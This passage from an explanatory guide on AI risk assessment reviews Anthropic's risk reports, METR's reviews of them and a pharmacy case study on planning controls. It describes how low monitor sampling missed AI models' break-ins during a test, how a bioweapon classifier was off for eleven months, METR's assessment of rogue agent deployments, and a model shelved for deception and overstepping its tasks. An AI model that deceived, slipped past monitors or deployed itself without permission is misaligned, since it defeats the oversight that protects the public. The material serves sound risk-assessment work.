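The incidents also weaken the claim that Anthropic would notice misbehaviour. Its models had gone through the misconfigured test many thousands of times, but the company found the three break-ins only when OpenAI's accident prompted it to look back. According to rud.is, all the cyber incidents happened in a type of internal traffic that the automated monitor samples at a rate of only 0.2%. If the monitor samples each call separately, it would have about an 18% chance of reading at least one call from a 100-call incident. Anthropic samples coding agents much more heavily. It has also temporarily stopped many tests that give models internet access and now monitors web-search tests in real time, as Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns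 AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

### A control that was off for eleven months

Anthropic uses classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations, to block help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk with models and judge their answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Only the vendors who supplied the contractors had vetted them.

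The gap was already about nine months old when Anthropic published its February report. The report lists real-time classifiers first among the protections on Anthropic's most capable models and rates the risk from known types of weapon as very low but not negligible. Anthropic had assumed that the control it assessed was working everywhere. In August it revised its view of the risk.

The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. The log for these contractors would therefore have shown no alerts whether or not any of them had asked something dangerous. As with the rushed update in the pharmacy's Bayesian network, one cause disabled two things, here a safeguard and the means of noticing that it had failed.

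Anthropic later used a newer model to search the transcripts it had kept. The search flagged 62 transcripts that were not authorised safety testing, and the company found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. This is better evidence than an empty log because it rests on what people wrote, but it depends on which transcripts Anthropic had kept and how well the model searched them. Anthropic also argues that real help with a weapon would take sustained interaction over weeks. That is less reassuring for this group, because its 50,000 people had 133 million exchanges, an average of 2,660 each, or about eight a day for eleven months.

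Vetting by vendors was also a weak substitute. In April 2026 contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a software flaw to obtain a key to several models, including Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. Anthropic says they got no customer data or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

A register can guard against such gaps if the team records where each control runs and when someone last tested it there. The pharmacy's check for customers in crisis might work on the website but not in the phone app. A staff member could send a test message through both each week to confirm that the check raises an alert and the alert reaches the log.

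### What METR concluded

Under its policy, Anthropic aims to have credible outside parties review its risk reports. Most of the published reviews come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and the risks they pose.

In May 2026 METR reviewed the February chapter on automated research, in which Anthropic had rated the risk from Opus 4.6 as very low. Anthropic relied heavily on a survey of its own staff about what the model could do. METR thought the survey gave little evidence about the risk because its sample was small, its answer options were coarse and its framing was poor. METR's earlier research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR criticised the argument, too, for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially well before it could do all of it.

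METR still agreed with the rating. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it had run its own tests since the model's release, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field of research. An assessor who checked only whether the rating was right would have missed the weakness in Anthropic's method. The same method could give the same reassuring answer about a more capable model, when that answer might be wrong.

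Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August argument on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

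The reason for a low risk rating matters as much as the rating itself, because a rating that depends on a model's limited capabilities could be wrong for a stronger model, while one that depends on safeguards might still hold. Anthropic was already using an unreleased model, which it calls Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5.

The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly light, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions before publication.

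METR had much more access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August chapter on automated research. METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The February version of Anthropic's policy set the main threshold for automated research at the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Anthropic revised that threshold in August.

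METR separately estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate resembles the February threshold, but the comparison periods differ and AI caused only part of the speed-up, so careful readers could disagree about whether the company had crossed its line. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, thought that it had.

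Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap, and accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. His argument is plausible, but the redactions leave the public relying on a reviewer that depends on Anthropic for access.

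### Other companies

Graders have compared companies mostly by what they promise. In July 2025 the non-profit SaferAI scored companies on how well they identified and prepared for catastrophic risks. Anthropic came top with 35 out of 100, according to Semafor's *AI firms unprepared for existential risk, major reports argue* (2025). The Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, also put Anthropic first, with a C+. These scores are more than a year old and predate the risk reports. Grading a written plan also couldn't have revealed that a classifier was off.

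METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and private information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR organised the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them hard to shut down. It expected that to change substantially within months.

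METR acknowledges the limits of this exercise. Until a company approved the use of its private information, it could leave without the public finding out, so readers can't tell whether a company beyond the four named joined, saw a bad draft and left. METR allowed redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim if it was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It attributes some of these choices to its need for good working relationships with the companies. But the participants couldn't veto the final report, an improvement on some earlier arrangements.

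Companies' own publications differ in the risks they cover. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, argues in *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* that developers should consider whether misaligned behaviour could spread between agents while they are in use. It found that only Anthropic's Mythos report explicitly discussed this, and that Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 system card contained no substantive analysis of loss of control.

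OpenAI has shown that internal tests can stop a release. In September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release the next month. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to Reuters, the Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. Cancelling a launch is costly, so the decision is stronger evidence that OpenAI takes its standards seriously than a written framework is. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was out by November, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195*. Withholding a model from customers doesn't by itself protect a company that keeps using it internally, where METR looked for rogue deployments.

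### Everyday harms outside the reports

Anthropic's risk reports have no chapter on fraud, fabricated images, biased decisions, wrong medical advice or emotional reliance on chatbots, although such harms make up much of the incident record. They also have no chapter on cyberattacks, even though cyber incidents were the biggest reason the August ratings changed.

Anthropic says it keeps the scope narrow so that the policy stays focused on the most severe risks instead of growing to cover every obligation, and because it deals with other concerns elsewhere. It uses "catastrophic risk" to mean harms on the scale of existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, well above the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries in the Californian and New York laws. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, and its February report refers readers to its usage policy and its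 research on society for other harms.

A report on global catastrophes should sensibly be short enough to use, and the August report is already 186 pages long. But the other documents serve a different purpose. Anthropic's Transparency Hub, for example, gives figures on enforcement, which don't measure the remaining risk. Between July and December 2025, Anthropic reports, it received about 52,000 appeals against account bans and upheld about 1,700 of them. It also sent 5,005 pieces of content to the US clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation.

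Anthropic does test how its models handle some everyday harms. Ryan summarises the advice it published on such tests in November 2026. Anthropic warned that a model which refuses every question about suicide could score well on a test of refusals while failing to direct anyone to help. It also recommended testing long conversations, because a model may handle the first message well and the fifth badly. This advice would help the pharmacy write better tests for its crisis row.

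OpenAI's safety reports at each launch may cover more of these harms, but David Robinson, who led their writing, has resigned. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, describes Robinson's worries as mostly about ordinary harms and quotes him saying that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". Robinson was in a good position to judge the assessments, but one insider's account can't establish how good they were.

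The pharmacy's superintendent pharmacist could cite Anthropic's report in the row on biological weapons, and would now know to ask whether the classifiers run on the pharmacy's own traffic. The report contains nothing to cite on wrong doses or customers in crisis. Anthropic could cover these harms in its existing format, with a threat model, evidence, controls, a rating and an outside review. A chapter on conversations about suicide would probably have better evidence than the one on sabotage, because people already have such conversations with chatbots and clinicians could judge a sample of the replies.

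## Judging uses that do not exist yet

Clinicians could judge how a chatbot handles conversations about suicide because people already have those conversations with it. The pharmacy's agent has no reordered prescriptions to sample, because the ordering system refuses its requests. Managers may want to lift that block one day, and the pharmacy needs a way to judge the risk before they do.

A future use can be uncertain in different ways, which call for different methods.

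| What nobody knows yet | Example at the pharmacy | Methods that fit |
|---|---|---|
| How a familiar system will behave in a new use | Managers let the current agent reorder prescriptions | List possible uses, then test the system on past requests |
| What a new model will be able to do | The supplier's next model can fill in forms on doctors' websites unaided | Search by capability, ask experts, watch indicators |
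| What many uses will do together over years | Most pharmacies run similar agents, and customers stop talking to pharmacists | Write scenarios, pool data across organisations |

A new use is easiest to judge when the system is already familiar. The pharmacy can give its agent last year's telephone requests and compare its answers with what the staff did. The pharmacy can't test a model that nobody has built, so it depends on trends and expert judgement. Tests are also little help in judging the combined effects of many uses, which no single organisation causes or sees.

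### Listing the possible uses

A list of possible uses should include foreseeable misuse. At the pharmacy, that could mean a husband who reorders his wife's tablets from their shared account, or a customer whose own AI assistant does the ordering. People who build AI often skip this work. In a study of 32,000 model cards, only 17% to 23% had the sections on intended uses and on risks filled in.

*ExploreGen* (Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2024) presents a GPT-4 tool that lists possible uses of a technology and describes each one in five parts. A team can use the same five parts without the software by writing down the intended use and changing one part at a time.

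| Part | Intended use | One change | What it brings to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | Online pharmacy | A care home | One login for forty residents |
| Purpose | Replace medicine that is running out | Stock up before a shortage | Hoarding, and empty shelves for others |
| Capability | Find a prescription and reorder it | Notice that someone has stopped ordering | Reminders to people whose doctor ended the treatment |
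| User | The pharmacy | A customer's AI assistant | Orders that no person has read |
| Person affected | The customer | The customer's mother, who has dementia | Nobody asks her whether she still takes it |

Herdel and colleagues tried the tool on facial recognition. They gave GPT-4 a list of 46 fields, such as education and border control, and it produced 138 uses. It labelled eight of these unlikely, including detecting plant diseases. In studies with 25 people who develop AI or check its legal compliance, majorities considered the other 130 realistic, and 39 of those were not yet in use. Sixteen of the 138, including identifying illegal loggers and verifying the identity of asylum seekers, did not appear in any of three million research papers.

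The list also covered 72 of the 75 uses that Herdel and colleagues found in a literature review. This suggests that the list was broad, but not that GPT-4 can foresee new uses, because it had probably learned from much of the same literature. A better test of foresight would be to generate a list now and check in five years which new uses were on it.

GPT-4 also sorted the uses into the AI Act's risk categories, and its label matched the majority view of three compliance specialists 94.5% of the time. But the specialists saw GPT-4's label and reasoning before they answered, and they agreed with each other only moderately (0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-4 labelled identifying suspects in recorded video "high risk", while two specialists thought the Act should prohibit it and the third thought the risk was limited or low. A team could reasonably use such a tool to add uses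 to its list and have people rate the risks.

The compliance specialists found the list useful, but developers were less keen. One felt overwhelmed by it, and others said they are usually given a use that someone else has already defined. At the pharmacy, the list would be more useful to the superintendent pharmacist and the telephone staff than to the engineers.

### Searching by capability, knowledge and access

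An attack catalogue such as ATLAS can't include attacks that need a model that doesn't exist yet. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts from the system instead. It adapts to general-purpose AI the nuclear and aerospace practice of tracing chains of events and estimating the chance of each step. Assessors look for the start of a harm in the system's capabilities (what it can do), domain knowledge (the information it has) and affordances (what its surroundings let it reach). A fourth heading covers the people, institutions and natural systems that the harm affects.

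Assessors imagine one item at a time at its highest plausible level and leave the others unchanged. For the pharmacy, this identifies threats that don't depend on any known attack.

- **Access.** The agent can reach the ordering system and doctors' inboxes. One planted instruction could then alter a prescription as well as a refund.
- **Knowledge.** The agent knows so much about how medicines interact that customers stop asking a pharmacist, who might have noticed that they looked unwell.
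- **Capability.** The agent can pursue a goal for weeks. It might keep asking a surgery to approve a repeat prescription until a busy receptionist agrees.

Wisakanto and colleagues also distinguish harm caused by incompetence, where the system fails at something people want, from harm caused by competence, where it succeeds at something they don't want. A team assessing an agent that reorders medication will quickly think of it ordering the wrong tablets, but may overlook it correctly reordering sleeping pills every month for someone who has become dependent on them. Next, the assessors look at pairs of capabilities. Memory and access to orders are each fairly harmless, but an agent with both could learn to repeat a mistaken order.

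The assessors then trace each chain forwards from the system and backwards from the harm. They rate severity on six levels and likelihood on nine, from at least 1 in 10 down to less than 1 in a trillion, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each rating. When team members' estimates differ widely, they compare reasons and keep the highest estimate that someone can justify well. The summary for each category shows only its highest-rated risk. This stops an average from hiding the worst case, but it hides the combined risk of several scenarios. If a category contained 20 independent scenarios with a 1% chance each, the chance of at least one happening would be about 18%, but the summary would show 1%.

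There is little evidence yet on how well the method works. At publication it was a spreadsheet in early user testing. Specialists from high-risk industries had reviewed it and liked its structure, but their approval doesn't show that it finds more real hazards than other methods. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that people are bad at telling small probabilities apart, that examples in the spreadsheet may narrow assessors' thinking, and that a deep assessment takes more expertise and time than many organisations have. They chose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. That seems the right choice for a use that nobody has built, because precise answers aren't available.

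### Scenario planning

Nobody can put a useful probability on how millions of people will get their medicines in 2030, but a team can still prepare by using scenario planning. It writes several scenarios, each a short, consistent account of how the world could look at a given date, so that it prepares for more than one possible future. Planners at the oil company Shell made the method famous in the early 1970s, when they had managers think through a sharp rise in the price of oil before it happened.

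The team starts with a decision, in this case whether to build reordering into the agent. It lists the forces that will affect the result, sets aside those it is fairly sure of, such as an ageing population, and picks the two uncertain ones that matter most. For the pharmacy, these are how reliable models become and who does the chatting.

| In 2030 | Customers chat themselves | Customers send their own AI assistants |
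|---|---|---|
| **Models are reliable** | Reordering is routine, and pharmacists rarely look at an order | Assistants buy each medicine wherever it is cheapest, so no pharmacy sees a customer's whole record |
| **Models are unreliable** | Customers use reordering anyway because rivals offer it, and wrong orders get through | Two systems pass each other's mistakes along, and nobody reads the exchange |

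The top right cell contains a harm that the team could not have found on its data-flow diagram. If a customer's assistant bought a blood thinner from one pharmacy and a strong painkiller from another, each order would look correct, and neither pharmacy would see that the two are dangerous together.

Scenarios built on only two uncertainties leave out a lot, such as a change in the law or a shortage of pharmacists. They can also mislead, because detail makes a story easier to believe but less likely to come true. If there is a 40% chance that most customers will use assistants, and a 50% chance that the assistants will shop by price if they do, the chance of both is only 20%. The pharmacy's team should therefore use its scenarios to find controls and early signs of change, and should not rank the scenarios by how convincing they sound.

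### What 272 experts expect by 2030

Where a risk has no history, assessors often ask experts for numbers. SaferAI asked nine specialists for its ransomware model. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, drew on 272 experts from 37 countries, who considered 24 kinds of risk. Their estimates gave every risk more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, which is very high compared with the incident record.

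The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see the group's anonymous answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. 214 experts completed all three rounds, held in September, October and November 2025. Experts rated only the risks they had said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level was over the five years to 2030. They did this for two scenarios, "business as usual", with no new measures specific to AI, and "pragmatic mitigations", with cost-effective efforts by governments and organisations.

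Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. These are the five with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 12% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% |
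| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% | 5% to 10% |

Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10% with mitigations. The experts may have had very different mitigations in mind, because Saeri and colleagues deliberately described them only briefly.

The 12.8% for false information covers more than the chance that it will kill a million people. "Catastrophic" also included losses of at least $100bn and intangible harms such as global democratic collapse or a worldwide loss of privacy. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group that published the data, experts were told to use the highest level that any type of harm reached, so an expert could have had a breakdown of public trust in mind and no deaths at all. The question was also about harm over five years, not a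 single event. A fraud that cost $20bn a year would reach $100bn by the end of the period, although it would look like an everyday harm throughout.

The percentages are also beliefs, not frequencies, as Saeri and colleagues state. Each is an average of the experts' estimates, and the experts disagreed most about the worst outcomes. If eight experts put a risk at 5% and two at 80%, the average is 20%, which none of them believes. The 95% intervals describe how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how far the whole group might be from the truth.

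The panel's estimates can be partly checked in 2030. Its business-as-usual figures imply that the expected number of risks reaching the catastrophic level is at least 2.5 of the 24, a sum that is valid even though the risks are linked. Because the risks overlap, several could reach that level together, or none could. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore be moderate evidence that the panel was too pessimistic, provided the world had carried on roughly as usual.

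The figures may be too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to answer a survey on its risks, and these experts rated the risks they had chosen to work on. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled generalist forecasters did. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America. On the other hand, everyone answered before the AI advances of 2026.

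The panel's answers don't clearly support either side of the dispute about everyday uses and mass-casualty scenarios. False information, among the most familiar harms from chatbots, ranked in the top five for severity. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th for severity but eighth when all the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most. The study didn't cover which measures would work or what they would cost, so a high rating alone isn't a reason to spend money on that risk first.

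### How forecasts about AI have fared

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd compared 18 months of forecasts of AI progress, including his own, with what happened. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it by less, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

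| Forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| Todd, August 2025: AI will score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, and 94% by September 2026 |
| Most forecasters: by the end of 2026, AI will manage tasks that take people three hours, with 80% reliability | April 2026 |
| Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024: AI will solve an important open problem in mathematics in about 2054 | AI had solved hundreds by October 2026 |
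| Most forecasters: no large effect on economic output or employment yet | Correct |

Forecasters don't always err in the same direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for that year were mostly close. Its respondents expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecast for Cybench, the set of hacking exercises that SaferAI uses as a key risk indicator, was 20 percentage points too low. An analysis of an earlier forecasting tournament, written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, found that people underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research output and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

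Forecasters have therefore tended to underestimate AI's abilities and sometimes to overestimate its effects. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, predicted in 2016 that the profession of radiology would disappear within about five years because computers would read scans better. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), an opinion article against regulation, quotes him explaining his mistake. He said that cheaper readings led hospitals to carry out more scans, and that he had based his picture of the job on one former student who "never talked to people". He mostly misjudged how people would use the technology and what else the job involves.

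A catastrophe requires a capable AI, people who use it dangerously, and safeguards that fail. The record of benchmark forecasts is only evidence about the first, so it doesn't show whether the Delphi panel was too optimistic or too pessimistic. The superforecasters who think catastrophe is less likely than specialists do were also the slowest to foresee what AI could do, but neither group has a track record of forecasting catastrophes.

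### The reordering row, with triggers

Given these errors, the pharmacy should estimate what models will be able to do separately from what customers will do with them when it writes its own register. It should also expect the abilities to arrive sooner than seems natural.

The first version of the reordering row was to be reviewed when someone proposed a new tool or permission. By then a manager may already have promised the feature to the board. The team now records and dates the row's assumptions, and gives each one an indicator, a trigger and a fixed response. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend key control indicators, which show whether a control still works, in addition to key risk indicators, and the pharmacy uses both.

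| Assumed on 1 December 2026 | Indicator | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ordering system refuses the agent | A dummy order that staff send from the agent's account every Monday | The system accepts one | The head of customer systems disables the account within the hour and checks every order since the last refusal |
| Few customers want to reorder by chat (about 300 ask each week) | Weekly count of such requests | More than 600 in a week | The chief operating officer commissions a threat model before anyone discusses a launch date |
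| Staff don't copy orders from the agent's summaries | Monthly check of 50 orders against patients' records | Any order that repeats an error from a summary | The superintendent pharmacist stops staff using summaries for orders and treats the practice as a new use |
| The supplier's model can't operate websites by itself | Supplier's release notes, and 100 ordering tasks on a dummy website | A new model or tool, or five tasks completed | Engineers keep the old version until the team has reviewed every account the agent can reach |

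The first indicator tracks a control and the other three track the risk. The count of requests may be the most useful, because it measures the pressure to lift the block months before anyone proposes lifting it. The third covers a case in which the new use begins without anyone deciding to allow it.

Suppose that requests pass 600 and the managers want to go ahead. The pharmacy handles about 100,000 repeat orders a year. Before any test, the team guesses that the agent would get 0.1% to 2% of them wrong, and that a pharmacist checking each order would catch 80% to 95% of the errors. On these guesses, between 5 and 400 wrong orders a year would reach patients. That range is too wide to justify a decision, but it shows that the team should measure the agent's error rate.

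The team then has the agent draft orders that nobody sends, and compares 3,000 of them with what the staff ordered. It finds six errors, or 0.2%. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between 0.07% and 0.44%, which lowers the yearly figure to between 4 and 90. The team enters the range in the register with the date, the model's version and the assumption about pharmacists, who may check less carefully after months of correct drafts. To test this, the team should add a few deliberate errors to the drafts each week. If the supplier changes the model, the 0.2% no longer applies.

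### Controls that hold up across several futures

The pharmacy must choose its design before it knows which of its four scenarios is closest to the truth. It can let the agent place orders automatically within fixed limits, have a pharmacist approve every order, or keep reordering out of the chat. The team makes a rough guess at what each option would cost per year under each scenario, counting staff time, lost sales and a sum of money for harm to patients.

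| Yearly cost, £000 | Reliable models, customers chat | Reliable models, assistants | Unreliable models, customers chat | Unreliable models, assistants | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic orders | 20 | 150 | 400 | 900 | 780 |
| Pharmacist approves each order | 120 | 140 | 180 | 220 | 100 |
| No reordering by chat | 220 | 320 | 100 | 120 | 200 |

Regret is how much more an option costs than the best option in the same future. If models turn out unreliable and customers send assistants, automatic orders cost £900,000 and the best option costs £120,000, so the regret is £780,000. Approval by a pharmacist is the best choice in only one of the four futures, but its regret is never more than £100,000 a year. That gives a manager who can't say which future is likely a good reason to choose it.

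This method ignores probabilities, which is a weakness when the team knows something about them. If it were 95% sure of reliable models and customers who chat for themselves, automatic orders would cost about £64,000 a year on average, even if the other 5% were the worst case, against £125,000 for approval. A cautious manager might still prefer approval, because most of the £900,000 would be harm to patients who never agreed to the risk. The method also doesn't protect against a future that isn't in the table.

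Some controls are useful in almost any future because they work regardless of why something goes wrong. A monthly cap on how much of any medicine one account can receive helps against model errors, theft, faulty assistants and hoarding. So does a switch that turns off ordering but leaves the rest of the agent running. The pharmacy can install both at little cost before it decides anything else.

### When change outpaces review

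A trigger has to leave enough time for the work it starts. Suppose the team thinks that a model able to work alone on two-hour tasks could reach the ordering system through a forgotten staff account. The team tests monthly, needs two months for a review and takes three months to change its systems, so six months may pass between a model reaching the trigger and the repair being ready. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every four months, it will grow about 2.8 times in those six months. The team would have to set the trigger at about 42 minutes to be ready by the time models can handle two-hour tasks. If the length doubled every two months, the trigger would have to be 15 minutes.

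Choosing a safe setting requires forecasting the pace of AI progress, which forecasters have often got wrong. Todd says he made errors partly because he had not appreciated that a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. A team that sees a score rise by two points may therefore think it has plenty of time. A benchmark also stops measuring progress once models solve every task in it.

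The pharmacy can depend less on timely reviews by letting the agent's permissions expire. Under an ordinary trigger, the agent keeps its powers until someone finishes a review. If its permission to draft orders instead lapses after 90 days, or as soon as the supplier changes the model, a late review means that customers telephone their orders as before, and no patient is exposed to an untested system. However, the service will sometimes stop unnecessarily, and a superintendent who has to renew the permission four times a year may start to sign without looking. The pharmacy should therefore require a fresh test result with each renewal. It should also ask its supplier for notice of model changes, because the trigger won't help if the pharmacy learns of a change afterwards.

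A trigger in a single register will not catch the slow, combined effects of many uses. Suppose that 1,000 pharmacies each miss about four dangerous combinations of medicines a year, and that the spread of AI assistants raises the average to five. Each pharmacy's count varies by about two from year to year through chance alone, so none of them would notice. The total across all 1,000 would rise from 4,000 to 5,000, while chance would change it by only about 63. Detecting the rise requires adding up the counts, which a medicines regulator is better placed to do than any pharmacy or AI developer. The regulator would have to use the same definition of a missed combination for everyone and begin counting before pharmacies adopt the assistants, so that it has earlier figures for comparison.
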